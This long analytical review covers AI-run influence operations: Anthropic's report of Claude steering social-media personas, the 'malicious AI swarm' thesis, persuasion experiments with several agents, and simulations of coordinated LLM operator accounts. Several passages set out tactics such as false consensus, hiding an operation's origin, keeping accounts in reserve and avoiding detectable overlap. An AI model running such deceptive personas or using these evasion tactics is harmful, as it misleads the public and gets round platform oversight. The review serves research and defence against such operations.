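
Nearly everything in the published description concerns personas engaging with real users' posts, and it doesn't show several personas backing one another in a single thread. This matters for what coordination can add, because personas can give a false impression of independent agreement only to a reader who meets more than one of them. Suppose 25 personas each contact 200 people at random. In an audience of 50,000, only about 5% of the people they contact would hear from two or more personas. In a community of 5,000, about 41% would. The real overlap would be larger, since other people read the threads too. If the clients' audiences were whole countries, and nobody steered the personas towards the same people, most of those contacted would have met only one persona, which is much closer to the effect of a hundred separate chatbots than to that of a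 crowd.

### How Anthropic found it

Anthropic used several tools to find and investigate the misuse described in its report. Clio sorts large numbers of conversations into groups so that analysts can spot patterns without reading each one. Hierarchical summarisation condenses individual exchanges and then condenses the summaries. Classifiers are programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers for particular kinds of harm. Anthropic doesn't specify which of these tools first detected the operation.

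Summaries are useful here because a single request may look innocent. A novelist might ask whether a Welsh teacher would comment on a picture of a heron. Thousands of requests from one customer, asking whether a hundred invented people would comment on real users' posts, are much harder to explain as research for a novel.

The developer also has information that no social media platform gets. When Claude chose to ignore a post, nothing appeared on X or Facebook, so the platforms had no record that anyone had considered responding. Each platform could examine its own accounts, but the requests to Claude covered the accounts on both, along with the objectives they served. A platform that finds two accounts behaving alike usually has to infer why, whereas a developer may have the instructions.

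The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a later case in which OpenAI found people in Russia asking ChatGPT for posts that then appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They had also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that the writers were Russian. The platforms received only posts from which ChatGPT had tried to remove those signs, while OpenAI had the instruction to remove them.

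Platforms know more than AI developers about what happens after a post goes up. They have data on who replied, who followed the account and where the operators logged in from. A developer gets that information only if the operators feed it back into the model or the developer's investigators look up the accounts.

A developer can sometimes act before misuse has any effects to measure. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned an account building a commercial surveillance platform before the platform went into use. The influence operation, however, was already running when Anthropic caught it, and Anthropic's post doesn't give its start date.

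Anthropic says only that it banned the associated accounts on its service, though The Hacker News describes the operation as disrupted and Abidi reports that it has been taken down. A ban has limits because the personas were records in the operators' system, which another model could read. Anthropic doesn't say in its post what happened to the accounts on X and Facebook, or whether the operators continued elsewhere.

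The operators might have moved to a model that no outside company monitors. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* notes that small models can run on powerful consumer hardware, without the developer's oversight. It argues that such models are already good enough for lasting covert influence, and that the remaining difficulty is joining the parts together. Its evidence is that the models stayed in character and engaged in line with their personas' ideology, which supports the claim that they can run the accounts but doesn't show that the accounts would influence anyone.

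### Five reports with one source

*Incident 1054* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists five reports on the operation and the other misuse that Anthropic described with it. One is Anthropic's own post, and the other four recount what Anthropic found. One of those four, from ChannelE2E, cites The Hacker News, which was itself summarising Anthropic. Treating the five reports as separate confirmations would be a mistake of false independence, though nobody set out to cause it in this case.

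Later reports also changed some details. Anthropic reported more than a hundred accounts and tens of thousands of real users, but asimovaddendum wrote of dozens of accounts, and Abidi's article mentioned thousands of users. According to the database's summary, Anthropic couldn't confirm "downstream deployment", but Anthropic made that reservation about the other three cases in its post (stolen passwords, recruitment fraud and malware) and reported the influence operation as active. None of these differences comes from new evidence, so Anthropic's figures are the ones to use.

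SecurityBreak complains that the report contains none of the operators' prompts and no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could search for. There are reasons to withhold some of this, since prompts can instruct other operators and account details can expose innocent people. But without the missing details, nobody else can count the campaigns or check how Claude made its choices.

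The Russian case was easier to test because OpenAI's findings led to a named organisation, IBI, which praises Russia in its published index of countries' sovereignty. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that UNICEF had denied being IBI's partner. No comparable detail is available for the Claude operation.

Giving researchers access would be a partial remedy, but such access has been limited in other settings. In a pilot project with outside researchers, Anthropic kept the raw conversations on its own servers and didn't let the researchers see them. The researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for the company, subject to its review for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. The pilot wasn't about this operation, but a similar arrangement could let an independent researcher find out how many persona records went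 into a typical call without publishing any of the records.

Anthropic probably didn't invent the operation, since its report describes abuse of its own product. Selective reporting is a more realistic worry. Anthropic chose its case studies because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, so readers can't infer from them how common such operations were in 2025. The company also has an interest in reporting the misuse it caught.

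The clients remain unidentified, and the operation's commercial nature is itself an inference. The variety of the campaigns supports it, since it's hard to think of one organisation that would care about Kenyan development projects, Albanian politics and Iranian cultural identity all at once.

The link to any government is weaker still. Anthropic writes that the narratives are consistent with what it expects from state-affiliated campaigns, but it hasn't confirmed the connection. The Emirati government presumably wants Europeans to think well of its business climate, but so would a Dubai property developer or a consultancy that helps companies move there, and the posts could look the same whichever of them was paying.

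No one has measured the operation's effect on opinion either. More than a year later, DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether campaigns that use generative AI influence public opinion at all.

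## 2025 to early 2026: the argument that many coordinated voices do more than one chatbot

A network of personas may be able to do something that no single chatbot can, which is to make an opinion look widely held. Schroeder and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, first circulated this argument as a preprint in 2025, and the journal Science published it on 22 January 2026. They use the term "malicious AI swarm" for a set of AI-controlled agents that:

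- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

The operation that Anthropic reported in April 2025 was at most a partial example, because people set its objectives and it may not have adapted to its results.

The argument begins with an operation that seems to have failed. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the agency also had other aims, such as spreading distrust. But they treat the case as an example of what limits human operators, who cost money, post slowly and take a long time to try something new. Language models remove much of that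 cost. (The figures also fit an explanation that is less favourable to their argument. If most users rarely come across political posts from strangers, cheaper posts may not reach them either.)

Because AI makes labour cheap, a planner could put personas into largely unrelated communities, where each would support the same claim in its own way. The personas could also like one another's posts. A reader who sees a cyclist, a builder and a nurse agree about a toll bridge may conclude that most people share their view. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus", and they expect readers to be swayed more by what their peers seem to think than by the evidence.

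Their article contains no experiment of its own, and it describes the harms as conditional. For example, the harms would be larger on platforms that reward coordinated posting, and smaller if people moved to small communities or relied more on verified news outlets.

### Five possible gains

The argument combines five claims about what a network could add, and each needs different evidence.

| Possible gain | How it would work | Must one reader meet several personas? |
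|---|---|---|
| False independence | A reader counts comments from one source as several separate reasons to believe a claim | Yes |
| A changed sense of what others think | A reader comes to believe that an opinion is popular, and adopts it or stops arguing against it | Usually |
| Placement | The planner picks a persona that suits each community | No |
| Learning | The planner tries different messages and repeats the ones that get the best response | No |
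| Persistence | Personas stay in a community for months | No |

Personas that falsely appear independent can affect whether a reader thinks a claim is true. Personas can also change how popular she thinks the claim is, which can matter even if she doesn't believe it. A councillor may be sure that a bridge will lose money and still vote for it because her constituents seem to want it.

Placement, learning and persistence could all help an operation even if no reader met two of its personas. A firm with a thousand separate chatbots could pool their records and learn from them, and a single chatbot with a good memory could talk to the same person for a year. The claim that many voices do more than one therefore depends mainly on readers mistaking the personas for independent people, and on readers' beliefs about what other people think.

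Schroeder and colleagues also describe harms that don't require persuading anyone. Thousands of personas could abuse a politician or journalist until the target withdraws from public life, and one chatbot could hardly create the same impression of an angry crowd. Operators could also flood the web with text for future language models to learn from, and it would hardly matter whether people read it.

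### What five comments are worth

Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance to the claim that the toll bridge will pay for itself within ten years. She then sees a resident's comment saying that it will. She thinks a resident would say this 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Dividing 60% by 40% gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which measures how strongly the comment supports the claim.

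To update her belief, she multiplies the odds by this ratio. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, or 1/3.

- After one comment the odds are 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.
- After five independent comments they are 1/3 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 2.53, which is a probability of 72%.

If all five comments come from one resident with five accounts, they are no stronger evidence than one comment, and she should stop at 33%. Mistaking them for independent comments has added almost 40 percentage points. If they come from a firm that the bridge's backers are paying, they are not evidence, because the firm would have posted them whether or not the claim was true, so she should stay at 25%.

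Suppose the reader thinks, before reading the comments, that there is a one in ten chance that a single resident runs all five accounts. Even this slight suspicion removes almost two thirds of the gain from the extra voices, because the agreement is itself a sign of a single source. By her own estimates, five independent residents would all support the claim only about 3% of the time, while five accounts with one owner would all support it 45% of the time. After reading the comments, she should therefore raise her suspicion from 10% to about 65%, which leaves her 47% confident in the claim.

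| Suspicion of a single source before reading | Belief after five comments, if she suspects one resident | Belief after five comments, if she suspects a paid campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 72% |
| 1% | 66% | 59% |
| 10% | 47% | 34% |
| 50% | 36% | 26% |
| Certain | 33% | 25% |

A reader who thinks there is a one in ten chance of a paid campaign ends up at 34%, barely higher than if she had read one comment she fully trusted. So an operation gains very little from five agreeing comments if its readers are even moderately wary and reason this way.

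People seem to discount agreement when someone tells them it has a common source. Harkins and Petty found in 1987 that if people knew the sources had not formed their opinions independently, for instance because they had all sat on the same committee, several sources carried no more weight than one. It is less clear whether people do this without being told. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* calls people's sensitivity to this kind of dependence an open question. Its title suggests that the answer depends on how obvious the dependence is, and in a comment thread it usually isn't obvious.

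The calculation also leaves out the content of the comments. If five personas give five different good reasons for building the bridge, a reader can reasonably find all five persuasive, whoever wrote them. To isolate the effect of the number of voices, an experiment has to keep the arguments the same and vary only the number of speakers.

### Experiments with several voices

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, ran an experiment of this kind with 94 participants. (The reported group sizes, 31, 32 and 30, add up to 93.) Each participant discussed with one, three or five AI agents whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents agreed with the participant on one question and disagreed on the other. A single agent made all the arguments in turn, while groups of three or five divided the same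 arguments among themselves.

When the agents disagreed with the participants, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale. With one agent, opinions moved 0.16 points away from the agent's side. The 0.67-point difference is statistically significant, but with about 30 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.1. Three agents did better than one on video games but not on self-driving cars.

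Five agents did not do significantly better than one at changing opinions. Song and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five agents felt like coercion, and that some participants resisted it. When the agents agreed with participants, those with five agents ended up holding their views more strongly than those with three.

The participants felt more pressure to agree when several agents opposed them than when one did, about 3.8 compared with 2.9 on a seven-point scale. One participant compared the group of five to a high school clique. But participants didn't report relying more on what the group told them. Song and colleagues had told everyone that the agents were AI, so few participants can have mistaken them for independent people. The experiment therefore shows that a group can exert pressure even when people know its members are AI. Personas that pass for human might add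 to that pressure by seeming to have formed their views independently, although strangers on X are much easier to ignore than a group chat in a paid study.

One person repeating an opinion can create some of the impression that many people hold it. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, asked 177 students to read comments in favor of preserving open land, supposedly from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. The students then rated the focus group's support from 1 to 7 and estimated how many homeowners in the state agreed.

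| What the students read | Focus group's support (1 to 7) | Estimated support in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Three comments by three people | 6.22 | 72% |
| The same three comments by one person | 5.43 | 66% |
| One comment by one person | 4.66 | 57% |

Reading three comments from one person instead of a single comment raised the estimate for the state by 9 points. Attributing the comments to three people raised it by another 6. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so faulty memory alone doesn't explain it. Weaver and colleagues think an opinion feels popular when it comes to mind easily, even if the reader knows she has heard it from only one person.

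In a second experiment, 60 students read comments about whether the music company Napster should hire a chief executive from outside. Their ratings of the focus group's view, on a seven-point scale, were at least as high when one employee made three comments (6.05) as when three employees made one each (5.60). The University of Michigan's press summary, *Popular opinion not always so popular*, concludes that one person repeating an opinion has nearly as much influence as several people expressing it. This conclusion fits the Napster result better than the New Jersey one.

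If one persistent account can produce half or more of the effect, extra personas add less than they seem to. These figures also measure what the students thought other people believed, which can change without changing the students' own opinions.

The pattern of agreement can matter even if the number of voices stays the same. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 participants in group chats with three AI agents. There were three versions:

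- All three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- One agent opposed the participant and two supported them.
- One agent opposed the participant at first, and the two supporters later changed sides, one after the other.

On factual questions, opinions changed roughly 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more when all three agents were opposed from the start than when the supporters changed sides. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The measure counts movement in either direction, so it includes some participants who moved away from the agents.

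When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often inferred that the agents were coordinating to pressure them, and held their own views more firmly. In the calculation about the bridge, suspicion can at most reduce the effect of the comments to zero. Here it could reverse that effect, which would be worse for an operation. Lee and Lee did not test a version with a single agent, so their results can't show whether three agents persuade more than one.

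Other agents can also help by playing the audience. In an experiment in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people changed their attitudes more if another AI agent in the conversation had already accepted the argument than if that agent held out. The paper concludes that agents' roles matter and that adding more agents is not enough. A central planner can assign such roles, which isolated calls probably can't do reliably. But in both experiments, the researchers had fixed the agents' behaviour in advance, much as Meliorator's designers fixed the roles of its personas, so the effects they found didn't require a planner that could adapt.

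Many engagement decisions lead to a like rather than a comment, and there is less reason to think that likes alone change much. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested a similar signal on Reddit. They randomly gave an award, a small badge visible to other users, to some of 2,442 posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users. The award came from an account that either looked human or openly identified as a bot. It came with a private message praising the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or announcing that the user had won a lottery.

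Users who received an award didn't post more in the next 12 hours than users who got nothing, and their later posts didn't attract more of a response. Awards that a bot gave by lottery may even have made people post less, but Oda and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for them, so that result could be due to chance. Many recipients wrote back to thank the giver, more often when the account looked human. For operators who want to get to know people, this may be the more useful result. Each recipient got only one award, and the experiment didn't measure opinions, so it doesn't show whether readers take a comment more seriously when they see fifty likes under it.

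Small experiments with students give direct evidence that repetition and extra speakers change people's sense of what others think. Groups of AI agents can also add pressure to agree. The evidence for the effect of false independence is less direct. People give less weight to agreement when they know it has a common source, so they would presumably give it more when an operation hides that source. But none of these experiments hid one source behind several human-looking accounts and then measured how far readers' beliefs moved.

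### What one chatbot can do

A single chatbot can be very persuasive if someone is willing to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

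| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The debaters had strong incentives and chose the issues themselves. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. It may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

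The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to messages of similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, so false claims seem to persuade people too.

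The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked with an AI model gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, compared with 7 pence more for those who talked with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Two large studies from 2025 had already suggested that facts were important to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in experiments led by Hackenburg, the factual content of a model's answers mattered more than personalisation or model size. Lin and colleagues found that AI agents could persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

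The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from talking to a human persuader, or any effect on donations.

### Whether a network adds anything except reach

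Someone who argues with a chatbot for 14 minutes takes in far more than someone who skims a few comments about a bridge. A sceptic could therefore say that conversations do the persuading, and that a network of personas only lets the operator reach more people.

Some evidence suggests that brief comments have little effect. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which 391 people gave their view on a basic income, penalty shootouts or weight loss drugs, read three comments from their peers, and gave their view again. The overall spread of opinion hardly changed, although people moved slightly towards more balanced positions on average. The experiment was designed to test how well language models imitate such changes, not to push people in one direction. An operator would choose three comments that all supported the same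 side, and these might have more effect.

Counting claims gives another rough comparison. The model with the length limit made about 12 checkable claims in six or seven messages, or roughly two per 50-word message. At that rate, five persona comments would contain about nine claims, and it would take about 20 comments to match the 37 claims in an ordinary conversation with a model that had no length limit. A thread with 20 long comments in favour of a toll bridge would look like a campaign, and few people would read to the end. Even this comparison probably overstates the network's persuasive power, because a chatbot can answer the reader's own objections, while a public comment may address somebody else's.

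Song and colleagues' experiment also leaves the question open. Their three agents did better than one, but the single agent moved opinions slightly the wrong way. Adding two more agents might help much less when the first chatbot already shifts opinions by 13 points.

The sceptic may be wrong to dismiss reach, though. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more. It is also hard to get people outside a paid study to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. Suppose 1,000 people see a thread about the bridge, and five of them would accept a private conversation. If each conversation shifted someone by 13 points, the total would be 65 points. The comments would match that if they shifted each reader by an average of 0.065 points. That shift is far too small for any of these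 experiments to detect, so they can't show whether comments produce it.

Personas in public threads can reach people who would never start a conversation with a chatbot, which is an advantage over running many separate chatbots. An operation could also combine the two, using comments to help find people who are willing to talk. But the operations that investigators have caught have mostly struggled to reach any real people.

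### Placement, learning and persistence

Part of the argument is that a planner can match personas to audiences. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to map the communities on a platform, identify what each one believes, and approach it in its own language and style. Research on personalised messages partly supports this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that Matz and colleagues found messages more persuasive when AI tailored them to a person's psychological profile, while the 2025 experiments led by Hackenburg found only small effects from personalisation.

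Those experiments changed the message to suit the reader, but placement also changes who appears to be speaking. A group of Welsh parents might listen to Nia, the invented teacher who writes in Welsh, and ignore an outsider who posts the same text. This is plausible, but it's an inference that the personalisation experiments don't test.

Learning across conversations is easier to assess because it depends on how much data an operation has. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could run millions of small tests, each comparing two versions of a message, and spread the version that does better. But small differences take a lot of data to detect. If 2% of people reply to one version of a comment and 2.5% reply to another, the planner would have to show each version to almost 14,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The operation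 from spring 2025 engaged with tens of thousands of accounts, enough for perhaps one or two such tests. If the better version doubled the reply rate from 2% to 4%, about 1,100 people per version would be enough, and the operation could have run a dozen or more tests.

Learning on that scale could still be useful, especially for finding out which messages fail badly. But likes and replies are a poor measure of persuasion, as the comparison with Cicero showed, and a firm can't assume that what works on Europeans who might open an office in Dubai will work on voters in Albania. Simulated networks of agents allow many more tests, but they replace real readers with artificial ones.

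The best argument for persistence is that the effect of a single conversation fades quickly. If a shift of 12.9 points shrinks to 1.9 within ten months, an operation that wants lasting change has to keep returning to the same people. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 17% of what remains disappears each month. A persona whose comments move a reader by just one point a month would then eventually leave her almost six points from where she started, provided that each month's effect adds to what is left of the earlier ones.

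That condition may well be false. A reader who has heard the case for the bridge six times could find the seventh comment tiresome, or grow suspicious of the commenter's interest in tolls. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. On the other hand, the persuaders in their experiments were all strangers to the participants, and the researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A persona that has spent a year in a local group may come to count as an acquaintance.

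Schroeder and colleagues go further and suggest that personas that stay long enough could gradually change a community's language, symbols and sense of identity. To test this realistically, researchers would have to place fake members in a real community for months without telling anyone, much as the operators do, and that would be hard to justify ethically.

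## Late 2025: simulations of whether agents need a planner to coordinate

AI agents that share a goal and know who their teammates are might coordinate without anyone directing them. If so, an operator wouldn't need to build a central planner to get much of the effect that Schroeder and colleagues expect from many coordinated voices. Researchers have mostly tested this in simulations.

### Ten operators and one hashtag

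Orlando and colleagues simulated a small social network modelled on X, with 50 accounts all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of them agreed with the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

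The simulation ran for 50 rounds. In each round, an account received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from a random selection of the others. It could then post, comment, share, like, follow someone or do nothing. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Shared goal:** each operator knew the objective but not who the other operators were.
- **Known teammates:** each operator also had the names of the other nine.
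- **Joint deliberation:** the operators knew their teammates and also met privately every five rounds. Each saw figures on how the group's posts had done and proposed three strategies. A separate agent, the orchestrator, merged the proposals into a ranked list of five and sent it to everyone.

The orchestrator gave the whole group the same advice and never told a particular account to answer a particular post. So even joint deliberation was not central coordination, and the experiment mainly tests how much sharing more information helps the agents.

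| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density of ties among operators (1 means all possible ties exist) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
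| Shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average number of posts in a chain of shares and comments | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

The shared goal alone produced a lot of coordination. Nine of the other 49 accounts were operators, so if everyone posted equally often, an operator that shared posts at random would have picked a teammate's about 18% of the time. Operators that didn't know who their teammates were picked a teammate's post 82% of the time. They were probably looking for posts that supported their candidate, and other operators wrote many of those.

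Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as joint deliberation. This is true of the ties among operators, where knowing teammates accounts for the whole increase in density. But deliberation could add few ties, because ten operators can have at most 90, counting each direction separately, and about 80 already existed without it. Deliberation contributed more on other measures. Knowing teammates accounts for about 60% of the increase in shares by ordinary users and less than half of the increase in overlap.

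These comparisons rest on only three runs per condition. With so few, the researchers' statistical test could not give a p-value below 0.1 even if every run in one condition scored higher than every run in another. They got significant results on some measures by comparing individual comments or pairs of agents instead, but those aren't independent of one another within a run. They report no test for the increase in shares by ordinary users. More runs would have taken a long time, since each round took about an hour and the whole experiment took about 450 hours.

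It is also unclear what the operators were told in the teammates condition. The main text says that no condition included explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix describes the teammates prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" to the shared-goal prompt. If the appendix is right, the operators received a list of names and instructions to coordinate, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

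Better coordination didn't bring the operators a more varied audience. Their score for how evenly engagement was spread across ordinary users was about 0.62 in all three conditions. More than 80% of users who already agreed with the campaign adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer operator posts containing it. Opponents took longer, but they adopted it faster under joint deliberation than in the other two conditions.

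The University of Southern California's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), opens by describing a wave of fake posts across three platforms two weeks before an election. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that this is "already technically possible". The simulation supports the claim that agents can amplify one another without a person guiding each step. It included no voters, so it did not test whether they would respond.

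### Malicious accounts with no planner

Malicious accounts can do damage in a simulation even if they follow fixed rules and make no plans. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) simulates a network without using language models. The network has about 10,000 ordinary accounts, linked as a sample of Twitter users were in 2017, and about 500 malicious ones.

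Each ordinary account has a feed of the 15 most recent messages from the accounts it follows. On its turn, it posts something new half the time and otherwise shares a message from the feed. The chance that it picks message *m* is proportional to

*appeal(m) × engagement(m) × recency(m)*,

where engagement is the number of times the accounts it follows have shared the message.

Suppose five accounts that a user follows have shared a message in favour of the toll bridge, and one has shared an equally appealing and recent message about a school play. The user is then five times as likely to pass on the message about the bridge, even if a single firm owns all five accounts. The rule counts accounts whether or not they are independent, so the user behaves like a reader who mistakes the five for independent sources.

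The malicious accounts post only worthless messages. Truong and colleagues vary three of their tactics:

- Infiltration is the probability that an ordinary account follows any given malicious one.
- Flooding multiplies the engagement of malicious messages, as an operation might do by posting very often or inflating its likes.
- Deception is the probability that a malicious message has the maximum appeal.

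The outcome is the average quality of the messages in ordinary users' feeds, compared with a network that has no malicious accounts.

| Tactic | Remaining quality |
|---|---|
| Infiltration of 10% | Less than 50% |
| Flooding that multiplies engagement by 64, with 1% infiltration | Less than 70% |
| Maximum deception, with 1% infiltration | About 70% |
| Infiltration of 10% with either flooding or deception at its maximum | 40% |
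| All three at their maximum | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration matters most. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) reports the same ranking from an earlier version of the model, in which quality dropped sharply once infiltration passed about 1%.

The ranking depends partly on how heavily the researchers applied each tactic. At 10% infiltration, an average user follows about 50 malicious accounts alongside 180 ordinary ones, and each malicious account has about 1,000 real followers, which would be a lot for many operations. At 1%, the user follows only about five malicious accounts. The result still makes sense, because even an appealing message can't spread among ordinary users if none of them sees it.

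The model takes the number of followers as given, but a planner seems most likely to help in winning them. An operation that has Nia chat about herons with a resident is trying to get the resident to follow her, whereas the model's malicious accounts never read ordinary users' posts. The model therefore suggests that accounts with followers don't need a planner to fill people's feeds with poor content, but it leaves open whether they need one to get the followers.

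In a further set of simulations, Truong and colleagues made ordinary accounts with many followers more likely to follow the malicious ones. The malicious accounts did less damage to the network as a whole than when their followers were random. Popular accounts' feeds filled with worthless messages that competed with one another, while most other users saw fewer of them. Targeting people who already shared a lot of misinformation was also less harmful overall. A planner that wants to reach a whole city might therefore waste effort courting its most popular residents. This hardly matters to a planner that wants to persuade only forty councillors, since it doesn't need to affect the average quality of everyone else's feed.

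### Central and decentralised control

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of central and decentralised control in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*. They simulated groups of malicious agents that spread misinformation or committed fraud in online shopping, and the decentralised groups did more harm. Those groups could also adjust their tactics to avoid detection when content was flagged. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to greater autonomy, which let the agents adapt their strategies.

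This is evidence against the need for a planner, but a planner doesn't have to reduce the agents' autonomy. It could choose which persona answers a journalist and let that persona's agent decide what to write. If the centrally controlled agents also had less freedom, their groups may have lost because of those restrictions rather than the planning.

On the ordinary tasks that Kim and colleagues tested, a central coordinator limited errors but didn't always help. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats control as a matter of degree, varying the size of the pieces of work that agents receive and the probability that they handle a piece in a decentralised way. Some kinds of task had a clearly better setting, others showed little difference, and no setting was best for all. Influence operations probably have no single best setting either, since flooding a hashtag and befriending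 a councillor are very different tasks.

A central planner also depends on the reports it receives. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), teams of language models defend a perimeter against intruders. Their messages can go missing, their radios have a limited range, and some reports are false. Teams with a commander were the most sensitive to these problems, and teams that decided by consensus were the least.

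Intruders also got through less often when the commander was a near-frontier model rather than a low-cost one. The difference was 12 percentage points when the network was perfect and 30 points when reports were false. An influence operation's planner would also have to work with misleading information, such as likes from other bots or friendly replies from people who are mocking the persona. But the game is only a loose analogy, because nobody in it has to be persuaded of anything.

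The simulation by Olejnik and colleagues, in which a manager guides the operator accounts, is closer to a real campaign. The researchers compared 13 pairs of runs. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

However, the comparison runs had neither operators nor a manager, so the difference measures the effect of the whole campaign. The manager might be responsible for nearly all of that effect or none of it. Runs with the same operators but no manager would show how much the manager adds.

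### What a planner could add beyond awareness

An agent can know who its teammates are and still not know what to do when they all want to do the same thing. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, one operator said it wanted to share a post because several teammates already had. This is a sensible way for one agent to support the team, but if all ten reason the same way, they all share the same post.

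The agents in that simulation couldn't easily have avoided this, because the network updated only after everyone had acted. An operator could see what its teammates had done in earlier rounds, but not what they were about to do in the current one. A central planner can make all ten decisions together and send two accounts. (So can a simple program that caps the number of accounts per post, although it wouldn't know which two to send.)

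Pile-ons can also expose an operation. In the simulation, pairs of operators had an overlap of 0.28 to 0.35 in what they shared, compared with 0.11 for pairs of ordinary users. Researchers use the same kind of measure to find coordinated accounts on real platforms. By this measure, the operators' accounts looked most suspicious in the condition that spread the hashtag best.

A planner could also prevent contradictions. Suppose Nia tells a resident that the toll will be £1, and Gareth tells her neighbour that it will be £3. A shared list of facts would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't cover things that personas make up as they talk. If Nia mentions that she met Gareth at a council meeting, his agent needs that information before somebody asks him about it. Cicero showed that a planner can keep several negotiations consistent, but the simulations of influence operations include no count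 of contradictions. Orlando and colleagues measured how similar the operators' posts were, but two posts can use almost the same words and disagree about the toll.

Holding accounts in reserve is harder to arrange without a planner. Each of the ten operators was told to make the hashtag as visible as possible, so none had a reason to stay quiet for a month. Suppose each pile-on an account joins carries a 5% risk of removal by the platform. An account that joins 20 has a 36% chance of surviving, while one that joins two has a 90% chance. A planner could use some accounts heavily and save others for the week of the vote. In a simulation that never removes accounts, saving them would only waste them.

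Finally, a planner could accept a worse result in one conversation to get a better one elsewhere. It might have the nurse concede to the journalist that the bridge will go over budget, because a councillor who is reading the thread will then trust her on safety. An agent that tries to win every argument wouldn't do this, but one that aimed to help the whole campaign might, if it knew that the councillor was reading and that the nurse would be talking to him next.

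Some proposals in the private meetings came close to this sort of planning. One operator suggested that members rotate their focus so that each covered a different part of the message. Another wanted to pair an account that posted often with one that had a more engaging style. But the group had no way to assign these jobs, and its posts became slightly more alike, with a similarity of 0.91 compared with 0.89 under the shared goal alone. (Ordinary users' posts scored about 0.62.)

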